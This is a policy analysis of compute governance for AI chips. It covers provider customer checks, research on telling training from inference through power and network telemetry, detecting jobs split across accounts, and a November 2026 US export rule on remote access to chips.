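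Large banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they hold accounts for smaller foreign banks whose customers' money passes through them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, says in *Correspondent Banking Services* (2016) that the large bank has to check the small bank, judge whether its controls are adequate, watch for unusual transactions and ask about them. The guidance does not require the large bank to check each of the small bank's customers.

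A fairly simple equivalent for AI would have the chip provider verify the inference company and its owners, record that it serves other people, and get its commitment to verify its users to an agreed standard. If investigators traced an attack to one of the servers, the inference company would have to identify who was using it or lose access to its chips. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have treated foreign resellers roughly this way, but probably not companies that sell only a ready-made model's answers.

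Full look-through makes more sense when the direct customer sublets the chips themselves. The final customer can then install any model it likes, and no company in between sees the requests. These customers are also far fewer than chatbot users, and each rents something expensive enough to justify a check. A law could therefore require the chip provider to know everyone who controls a whole server, and leave checks on a hosted model's users to the company that hosts it. The US government had to decide how far to follow such indirect access when it wrote its November 2026 rule.

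## Whether a provider can tell training, fine-tuning and inference apart

If a duty covers only some workloads, the provider has to know which customers are running them. It can ask, and most customers would probably answer honestly, but it needs a way to check. A company that rents raw machines has to work out the type of workload from how the hardware behaves.

Experiments in 2026 distinguished training from inference very well on single chips and small servers. They are much less informative about a commercial cloud with thousands of customers. A provider also cannot tell from a chip's behavior what the customer wants the output for.

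### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues read privacy policies and interviewed six companies between October 2023 and February 2024 to find out what providers know about their customers. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it, with false details |
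| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power, traffic between servers | Yes | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably by running more slowly |
| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No, by design | Only relevant if the provider gains access |

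Server data is harder to collect when the customer rents a "bare metal" machine and controls all its software. But the provider still runs the network and can measure the machine's electricity use.

For Heim and colleagues, the simplest estimate of how much computation a customer has used comes from the bill:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved.

If 1,000 H100s each run for 30 days at 40 percent of 10^15 operations per second, together they perform about 10^24 operations. At full speed they would perform 2.6 × 10^24, the most the customer could have done in the number format that rate applies to. A provider that records how busy the chips were can replace the assumed 40 percent with a measurement. None of these figures shows whether the customer ran one large job or fifty small ones.

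Electricity use is a poor measure of computation if the user is trying to hide some of the work. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this variation on A100 chips. In the worst case, an outside inspector with only a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because the hidden work might use a faster number format. With the strictest additional checks they considered, it fell to 5.9 percent. This uncertainty matters more for treaty inspectors than for cloud providers, who know how many chips they rented out and for how long.

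Heim and colleagues suggested that providers start identifying job types on the few hardware arrangements large enough for frontier training. The provider would record known jobs on those machines and use the data to set thresholds or train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new cases. When a customer asked for one of these arrangements, the provider would verify the customer's identity, ask what it planned to run and compare the answer with the classifier's result. Staff would follow up on unclear cases. Most customers would not go through this process because they rent too little computing power.

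### Why training and inference look different

A customer who wants 20,000 chips may be planning to do a large training run or to serve a model to many users. The connections between the chips are a useful clue to which, because pretraining needs fast links across the whole cluster, while a company that only deploys a model has little reason to pay for them.

Pretraining and inference also use chips differently over time. Chip use stays roughly constant for weeks during pretraining, while during inference it depends on users, who may send many requests in the afternoon and few at night.

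Network traffic differs for similar reasons. A training job exchanges data among its own servers in a regular pattern and has little contact with the internet, while a chatbot receives requests and sends answers all day. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) describes a system that diagnoses slow training jobs from network records alone and has run on a large commercial training platform since October 2024. It groups the chips that exchange data, then looks for the burst of traffic at the end of each training step. It identified the training jobs with 100 percent accuracy from one minute of records. But the system treats any group of communicating chips as a training job. This works on a platform built for training, but elsewhere the system would also mistake a large model spread over several servers for inference for a training job.

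Training and inference usually produce different patterns of power use. In each training step, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. They do this together, so the power use of a whole site can rise and fall about once a second. Inference servers continually add and drop requests, each on its own schedule, so their combined power use usually has no steady rhythm. Training also includes a brief update of the model's parameters, which ordinary inference does not. Memory speed limits this update, so the power use of a single chip dips for a moment.

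Parameters changing in memory would be the most direct evidence of training, but Heim and colleagues judged that providers could not yet observe this.

### Experiments on real chips

In 2024, Heim and colleagues discussed research in which classifiers told AI jobs apart with about 95 percent accuracy. They doubted the result would hold in a commercial cloud, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

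Rahman and Tajdari ran the largest experiment since then, described in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier used 30 seconds of data at a time to separate training, which included fine-tuning, from all other work, and was 98.2 percent accurate. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work.

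Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool the classifier with 20 families of disguises, such as slowing the chip down or imitating cryptocurrency mining. The original version missed many of them, but after retraining on some disguises, it usually detected others it had not seen. It did worst against an attacker who had studied its inner workings, detecting between 43 and 87 percent of cases. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training spread over several chips, though the largest servers had only eight. Rahman and Tajdari also assumed that the customer can't forge the readings, which is reasonable if the provider controls the underlying software, but much less so on bare-metal machines.

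A provider can measure the electricity directly instead of trusting those readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. The recorded jobs included 17 open-weight language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. All the training runs started from existing models, so the training category contained only fine-tuning.

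Four ways of disguising the training slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The most successful adjusted only a small share of the parameters and mixed these updates with inference. The classifier detected it 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, and at least 98 percent of the time after the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only the work a user had declared (inference and idle time) and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, this method caught at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. When training alternated with inference, it found all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

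The result is impressive, but the test model had only 168 million parameters, and the method needs a complete and honest sample of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the sample, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97 percent of it. A cloud provider would face this problem constantly, because customers change their software and start new jobs. The failure was worse when training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, because the monitor then missed one of the disguised runs completely.

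### Watching a whole data center

A provider might prefer to install one power meter for a whole building rather than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center and searched its power use for the regular pattern that training produces. They detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The method needed only two meter readings a second.

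The best disguise varied the amount of work in each step so that power use no longer pulsed regularly. It hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of disguised runs at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93 percent more computation to reach the same result, an increase that few companies would accept on a $50 million run but that would matter little on a $50 run.

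These results depend on a simulation whose model of inference has not been checked against real measurements. Kimpson and colleagues also note that some inference can pulse like training, such as a large batch job that processes thousands of documents with no user waiting, or the work of a group of servers that only reads prompts.

Real clusters also produce messier data. *SAKURAONE*, a 2026 description of a cluster used to develop language models, reports that the network switches combined traffic from different jobs, so the operators couldn't tell which job it came from. The system recorded traffic only once a minute, which hid the short bursts that training produces. Huawei's records avoid the first problem because they list which machines sent and received each data flow. A provider might therefore have to change how it collects network data before using that data to classify jobs.

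None of these experiments tested a classifier on the mix of customers that a commercial cloud serves. The evidence that a provider can tell these workloads apart is good for cooperative users on one to eight chips, fairly good for disguised training on the same hardware, and limited for anything larger.

### How many innocent customers a provider would flag

Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are running a workload that the government wants to know about. A classifier detects 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It finds 95 of the 100, but it also flags

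99,900 × 0.02 = 1,998

innocent customers. Only about one flag in 22 is correct. The table shows how this changes with a lower false-alarm rate, or if the provider first excludes customers who rent few chips.

| Customers checked | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Innocent customers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| All 100,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
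| The 1,000 largest | 2% | 95 | 18 | 84% |

The last row assumes that all 100 customers of interest are among the 1,000 largest. This is plausible for frontier training, and it supports Heim and colleagues' plan to filter by size first. If the government is looking for customers running small fine-tuning jobs, or for a criminal group with one server, filtering by size would exclude them.

Repeated checks increase the chance of wrongly flagging a customer. If the errors were independent, a monthly check with a 2 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 21 percent of innocent customers at least once in a year. Monitoring every chip continuously is harder still. At the rate in Kimpson's experiment, one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to combine readings over time and across the chips in each job. That should remove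 many random errors, but it won't help a customer whose legitimate work always looks like training.

Whether 1,998 mistakes are acceptable depends on what the provider does about the customers it flags. It could ask 2,000 customers to describe their work, but it could not reasonably cut them all off or report them to the police. The example also assumes that the classifier detects the specific workload the provider is looking for. Real classifiers detect training, which is legal and common, so even a perfect one would flag every university group that fine-tunes a model.

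### Jobs that don't fit one category

Pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to tell apart because they involve the same steps. Fine-tuning is usually smaller, but Cursor's additional training was larger than the original training of its base model. A provider might notice a customer copying a very large file onto the machines before starting, but the customer could be either fine-tuning an open-weight model or resuming its own unfinished pretraining.

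Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at a task, which is inference. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that generation took 49 percent of the time in each step for one workload and 58 percent for a version with longer reasoning. They cite other measurements ranging from about 70 to over 90 percent. *Seer* (2025) reports 63 to 87 percent for three commercial workloads.

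If generation takes 85 percent of the time in reinforcement learning and the same chips then update the model, most short recordings will contain only inference. The two experiments that used a power probe have a serious gap here. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording included a complete update, Kimpson left out windows with only part of a training step, and neither describes a test on reinforcement learning.

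Rahman and Tajdari came closer to hiding training by mixing it with up to 20 times as much inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs detected 52 to 60 percent of these disguises, and 87 to 100 percent after training on other disguises. So a provider can probably recognize reinforcement learning if the updates happen on its own chips and it watches for long enough. If another company updates the model, as happened with Cursor, the provider that generates the attempts will see only inference.

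A provider also cannot tell from measurements of power or traffic whether a customer is running a model to write training data.

Customers can also switch between types of work on the same machines. A company could run a chatbot during the day and fine-tune the next version at night, when demand is lower. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a university cluster that handled training, batch inference and models serving users. The researchers sorted the jobs by keywords in the records, which a cloud provider may not have. Kimpson's results suggest that continuous monitoring could detect the switches, at least on one chip. But a single label for each customer would be wrong for part of the day, so the provider would have to divide the chip-hours among the types of work.

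*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary". The distinction is already a poor boundary for reinforcement learning.

### Finding jobs split across accounts

A customer can also avoid a threshold by splitting the work among several accounts or providers. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way for providers to detect this practice, which it calls "compute structuring".

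They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that these providers can measure each job, and that they verify their customers. Providers would also share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator, using customer identifiers instead of names if necessary. They also assume that developers want to finish training within about 18 months, before the model becomes outdated. Their paper describes identity checks as already required, but the US Department of Commerce never finalized that requirement.

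Under this method, the provider first asks the customer what they are running. If the answer isn't training, the provider compares three quantities with thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the links between servers. A job that exceeds all three thresholds counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the total-operations threshold at 10^24 to catch the pieces of a larger run.

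The second part adds up a customer's jobs that may belong to one larger workload, which are those that run one after another and those that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If their total operations or combined speed is too high, someone inspects the customer. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model. If training takes 10^26 operations, finishing in three years requires about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed.

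Seferis and Fist argue for the method but did not test it on data. Their argument is convincing for a training run split into stages, because verified identities let the provider add up the stages. It is weaker for a run split into parts that run at the same time. Some methods of training on separate sites reduce communication about 500-fold, although the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each. They expect a frontier model's traffic to remain noticeable even after that reduction. But Cursor's updates were only a few gigabytes each, so reinforcement learning may already be an exception. Seferis and Fist also concede that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end.

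The 157 servers that could run 10,000 agents would pass 10^24 operations in less than a day if the provider assumed they ran at full speed, so the method would flag them as "potentially training" if they were all in one account. If the customer instead opened 157 accounts with one server each, each server would stay far below the speed limit and would take about five months to reach 10^24 operations. Copies of the model don't exchange data during inference, so the second part of the method would give the provider no reason to add the accounts' operations together.

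A provider could change the rule to add up everything a customer rents, regardless of traffic. This would work only if the provider knew which accounts had the same owner, and customers could evade it by using false names or front companies. The assumption of fewer than ten providers would also fail, because any company with a suitable server could host one of the copies. Compute structuring is therefore much harder to detect for inference than for training, and good identity checks matter more.

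### Privacy

Customers may reasonably object to a provider monitoring how they use its machines. To address this, Heim and colleagues exclude customers' code and data and rely on information that providers mostly collect already for billing and maintenance. They say that providers should explain in their terms of service what they collect, how long they keep it and how they use it. Privacy law may still be an obstacle, because a company that is allowed to collect data for maintenance isn't automatically allowed to use it to monitor customers for the government.

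The readings in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment contain no text, model parameters or training data. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that use more detailed measurements. Some recover a model's design from physical signals, and others reconstruct users' text from a record of which parts of a model were active. A provider might also learn about the plans of a customer it competes with.

Less detailed data would reduce these risks. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier did almost as well with 1/256 of the measurements. A provider could also delete the readings once it has classified the job, but it would then have little evidence if the customer disputed the result.

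Confidential computing might eventually allow more precise checks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how a chip could confirm a specific fact about a job without revealing the customer's code or data. For example, a customer might prove that it had only run a model and not changed its parameters. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use. A provider would not need them for a duty based only on how many chips a customer rents, since its billing records already contain that number.

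## The November 2026 US rule: a threshold on rented capacity, whatever it is used for

The United States adopted a rule based on rented chip capacity in November 2026. Companies now need a US license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if they know that the center will give Chinese customers access to more than a set amount of chip performance. The rule applies whether those customers train a model, fine-tune one or run thousands of copies, with one exception for recommendation systems.

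BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect when it was published on November 19, while the agency was still collecting comments. It also tightened controls on chip manufacturing and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule but announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule, according to Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

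### Why renting was legal

US export controls have restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips in Malaysia or Japan, because BIS had long held that renting a computer is different from receiving one. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this position to a January 2009 opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that export controls did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. BIS took a similar view of software on a US server, as long as foreign users could not download it.

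That was a reasonable reading of rules about moving goods. But the controls on AI chips are meant to limit what a company can compute, and a company can compute just as much on chips it rents as on chips it owns.

The government spent three years looking for a way to deal with this. In October 2023 BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) asked for comments, and researchers at GovAI and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology responded on remote access. The 2024 proposal on identity checks followed, but it covered only American providers and Commerce never finalized it.

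In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to export certain chips to China and made customer verification a condition of sale. According to IFP, a think tank, the revision allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which are one generation behind each company's best chips. The Federal Register text limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 percent of the amount shipped to customers in the United States. It also requires the final recipient to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

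So a data center in China that bought H200s under this policy had to screen its remote users, while a data center in Malaysia could rent newer chips to a Chinese company without any general duty to screen.

### What the rule requires

The rule regulates chips, though some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), describe it as treating remote access as an export. A company needs a license to export the chips, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country if it has "knowledge" that a data center will use them to provide restricted customers with more computing power than the rule allows. BIS decides on applications case by case.

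The restricted customers are companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo), and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The group includes China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is an aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP) of 12,000,000.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the 2024 proposal, so a company can't protect itself by avoiding the facts. The export rule therefore in effect requires customer verification, because a chip seller has to ask a data center who its customers will be, and the data center has to find out. BIS expects both to perform "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in the listed countries.

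The provider mainly needs to establish where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a passport or a certificate of incorporation may not show. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is clearly a restricted customer. A company that Chinese founders started in Singapore, and that is run from there, probably isn't. A company with a Cayman Islands holding company, a Singapore office and most of its managers in Shanghai falls between these two cases.

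The rule also covers indirect access. If a Chinese company rents from a Japanese reseller, which rents from a data center in Japan, the data center is still providing the computing power, so it has to know something about the reseller's customers, at least the large ones. The threshold keeps this look-through duty manageable because few of a reseller's customers rent hundreds of chips.

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company. The word "for" presumably extends it to a contractor that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese client. A Singaporean inference company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro for its own users probably would not be covered, even though Moonshot AI made the model, because Moonshot isn't getting the computing power. It probably would be covered if it ran the model as the back end of Moonshot's own app.

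Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains several provisions meant to prevent evasion. An operator can't stay below the limit by dividing a customer's chips among buildings if the buildings are "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data to operate as a unified whole. The rule also has no *de minimis* exception. Export controls often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of US technology, but under this rule a covered chip counts even inside a foreign-made server.

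The rule also covers changes made after the chips are sold. Suppose a data center in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, loses those customers a year later and wants to rent the chips to a company from Shenzhen. The original sale needed no license under this provision, but the new arrangement would need one, and whoever makes the change, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, would have to get it. A provider therefore has to keep verifying customers after it buys the chips, by checking each large new customer and noticing when an existing one comes under a Chinese parent company.

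Data centers that already provided this much computing power before the rule have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions".

It is less clear whether each customer has its own limit or all customers share one. In its explanation of the rule, BIS sometimes writes of computing power for "an entity" and sometimes for "companies". A data center serving ten Chinese companies with 100 H100s each would need a license if they share one limit, but not if each has its own. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. The firm also suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve restricted customers from the rest. That would make the total easier to measure under either reading.

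A second license requirement applies to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It doesn't depend on the 12,000,000 limit. Companies with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. A Malaysian company that wants advanced chips for its own data center now needs a license even if it has no Chinese customers.

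### How many chips make 12 million TPP

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate at its theoretical best. The formula is

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number.

Multiplying by the number of bits makes different number formats comparable. A chip that runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones gets the same score either way. If the formats give different scores, the highest one counts.

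An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s.

The table gives rough figures for other Nvidia chips, calculated from the company's published speeds. The newer ones come in faster and slower versions.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
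| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 to 40,000 | 300 to 333 |
| B300 | 54,000 to 60,000 | 200 to 222 |

This is a small amount of computing power for training a frontier model. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 percent of that speed, a customer exactly at the limit would need

10^26 / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

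or about 10.6 years, to reach 10^26 operations. Training with 8-bit numbers could cut that to a little over five years. Nobody would train a frontier model that slowly. A customer with the 20,000 H100s that could do it in a few months would exceed the limit 26 times over.

A Chinese company can still do a good deal of training below the limit. At the same 40 percent, it could repeat the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about four and a half months. Repeating Cursor's additional training for Composer 2 would take nearly two years, which is probably too long for a commercial product.

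The limit is also less than a third of the one Seferis and Fist proposed for detecting split training runs, which was equivalent to about 2,600 H100s.

TPP is a less accurate guide to inference. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time fetching parameters from memory than calculating, so memory matters as much as computing speed. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of faster memory instead of 80. A copy of Kimi K3 that needs 32 H100s should fit on about 16 H200s. The limit would then allow roughly 23 copies on H100s and 47 on H200s, although the rule treats the two chips as equal.

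The limit is equivalent to 25 to 28 of the B300 servers discussed earlier. At Spheron's rate of 64 simultaneous requests per server, a Chinese customer could keep about 1,600 agents writing continuously without anyone needing a license under this provision. That would cost about $43,000 a day at Runpod's list price. Running 10,000 agents would take 157 servers, about six times the limit, but a training threshold of 10^26 operations would not cover them.

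### The INF Tech case

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought the chips in 32 server racks of 72 chips each. INF Tech reportedly planned to use them for AI in finance and for scientific research such as drug discovery. The arrangement appeared to be legal because nobody had shipped the chips to China.

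At 40,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech had access to

2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million TPP,

which is between seven and eight times the new limit. At 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, the same chips would need more than 16 months to perform 10^26 operations. A provider watching for a training run of that size would have had nothing to report for over a year, and perhaps never, since INF Tech might have divided the chips among many smaller jobs.

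Under the November rule, the supplier of the chips would have needed a license before the first job started. The supplier would only have had to know roughly how many chips INF Tech would use and that the company is headquartered in Shanghai. Indonesia is one of the five countries with their own license requirement, so the sale to Indosat would have needed a license anyway. If Indosat still rents the chips to INF Tech, Indosat has until February 17 to get a license.

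The case shows that a capacity rule requires a provider to find out little and depends little on how dangerous the model is. A drug discovery model could raise biological risks, while a finance model may raise none, and BIS would learn which kind of model it was only from the license application.

### Training, running and recommending

BIS emphasizes training in its summary of the rule, saying that the restrictions will weaken the ability of companies from the listed countries "to train advanced SI models". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that agencies now use for artificial intelligence under Executive Order 14434.

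The longer explanation is broader, referring to computing power that companies can use "for training or running of advanced SI models". It also lists harms that come mainly from using a finished model, including cyber-espionage and disinformation. The threshold depends only on the performance of the chips, so a Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s is over the limit whether it uses them for pretraining or to answer customers' questions.

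Apart from the harms, another good reason to cover inference is that a training-only rule would require every provider with a large Chinese customer to prove what was running, and the customer could switch to training overnight. A capacity threshold does not depend on the uncertain measurements of power and network traffic that a rule based on workload would need.

The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" brings part of that problem back. These systems predict what a person will buy, watch or click on, and BIS exempts them because their use by online retailers and social media companies does not pose the same threat to national security. Running one for a large social network takes a lot of chips, so the exemption could matter to some of the biggest Chinese customers.

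A provider relying on it has to know what its customer is computing. Tests that distinguish training from inference don't help much, because a recommender system needs both. Developers train it on records of what people clicked on, then run it every time someone opens the app. Some newer recommenders also use the same type of neural network as language models, so the chips running them may behave similarly.

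Customers have a strong reason to claim the exemption because it removes the need for a license. A social media company could use 3,000 chips to rank videos in the evening and to fine-tune a language model at night. Or it could rent 1,500 H100s and use 800 for recommendations and 700 for a chatbot. The 700 are below the limit, so if the exempt chips don't count toward the total, whether the company needs a license depends on how its own software divides the chips.

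The provider would probably ask for a written description of the work, put a restriction in the contract and reserve the right to inspect. These steps may be enough for a company with a well-known app and a long record of using chips for it. A provider should be suspicious if a new company with no visible product claims to be running a recommender.

### Does Commerce have the authority?

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Companies already needed a license to export advanced chips for an entity headquartered in China, wherever it operated. A data center that buys chips to rent to such an entity gives it much of the same benefit, so BIS extended the license requirement to this use.

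The argument is strongest for new shipments because the chips still have to cross a border, and export controls have long depended on what the recipient will do with a product. BIS only has to claim that it may block chip shipments to a data center based on who will use the chips, not that remote access is itself an export.

It is weaker when the chips are already abroad. If a data center in Japan replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one, the chips stay in the same racks and the same company owns them. Export regulations count a change in end use as a transfer, which gives BIS a basis for requiring a license. But the operator could reply that the chips' use has not changed, because the data center is still renting them out. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support that reply, because in them BIS held that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. Wiley's view is that the new rule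 narrows that position considerably but does not entirely overturn it.

Data centers that continue serving an existing Chinese customer are even harder to cover, because neither their chips nor their customers have changed. This may be why BIS warns them of future export restrictions. BIS can deny a company more chips without proving that the company broke the law by using the ones it already had.

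Morrison Foerster also calls the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects with Chinese users "significant but contestable". If chips intended for a Chinese company's use already required a license, some operators may have broken the law while relying on BIS's published opinions. That would be harsh, and a company facing penalties would have good grounds to fight them.

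A court may not settle the matter soon, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency rules. A company that thinks BIS has exceeded its powers has few ways to challenge it except as a defense in an enforcement case.

Congress could settle whether Commerce has authority over remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly add remote access to what Commerce may control. The bill had not become law by early December. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, still lists it among legislation "on the way". Opponents of the November rule can cite the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. This argument is only moderately persuasive, since legislators also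 pass bills to remove doubt about a power that an agency probably has. The bill could go further than the rule in one respect, by letting Commerce control foreign access to chips that never leave the United States.

### The first weeks

Suppliers were stricter than the rule required. Before it appeared, Nvidia was reportedly telling foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A week after the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips told "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, that they would not supply them if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the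 matter.

The rule would let a neocloud rent several hundred H100s to a Chinese company. The neocloud's supplier may still prefer to ban such rentals, because it can't easily check whether a customer stays below the limit or gets more chips through a reseller. Losing a few small Chinese customers costs the supplier little compared with an export violation. The rule can therefore lead to bans on companies far below its threshold.

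Nvidia also now requires neoclouds to provide a list of their customers, with the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information that Faisal (2026) relays in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

This amounts to a private look-through duty imposed by the chip maker. Export controls are probably not Nvidia's only reason for wanting the lists. It has more orders than chips, it invests in some neoclouds, and it can use the lists to judge which of them will pay on time. Nvidia also learns from the lists who is buying computing power from whom, which the neoclouds may not want their main supplier to know. The lists give names and capacities, but not what anyone is running.

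Nanos and colleagues described other early effects, drawing partly on a report by the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries on the new list. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

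SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Delayed business may return once operators get licenses or find other tenants, so the permanent loss could be much smaller.

Thousands of B300s came up for resale, and the price of renting one fell by about 7 percent in a month, to $7.19 an hour. Some of this may have happened without the rule. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* describes growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips in 2027. Stan reports that Asian data centers were looking for American customers to replace the Chinese ones, and that China had threatened countermeasures.

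SemiAnalysis also expects that Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them overseas, though no one has yet observed this. The limit applies to inference as well, but inference is much easier to divide. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers in different countries, and each provider would stay below the limit. Splitting a training run that way would be slow and technically difficult, so the developer has a reason to keep it on a large cluster in China.

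Whether ten such rentals would stay within the rule depends on what counts as linked. Ten separate providers probably don't operate as a unified whole just because they share a customer, unless the customer's software balances its work across all of them. Each provider would see only its own rental, so someone would have to compare customer lists across providers to detect the arrangement. Nvidia may now be able to do this.

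### Customers outside the rule

The November rule depends on where a company is headquartered. The table shows how it applies to several customers. It assumes that the data center is in Japan unless it lists another location, and that the operator has no other restricted customers.

| Customer and use | Approximate TPP | License needed for this access? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, pretraining on 20,000 H100s | 317 million | Yes |
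| Chinese company, running 10,000 agents on 157 B300 servers | 68 to 75 million | Yes |
| Chinese retailer, recommender system on 2,000 H100s | 32 million | No, if the exemption applies |
| Chinese hacking group, open-weight model on one B300 server | Under 0.5 million | No |
| French company, any use of 20,000 H100s | 317 million | No |
| Chinese company, any use of 20,000 H100s in the United States | 317 million | No |

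The hacking group uses about 4 percent of the permitted capacity, so the rule gives the provider no reason to identify the group. A European criminal group could use a hundred times as much, and the rule still would not apply. Nor would it help with a company that loses control of its agents, unless that company is Chinese. BIS mentions espionage and cyberattacks as reasons for the control, but the rule covers them only when they require a large, identifiable Chinese customer.

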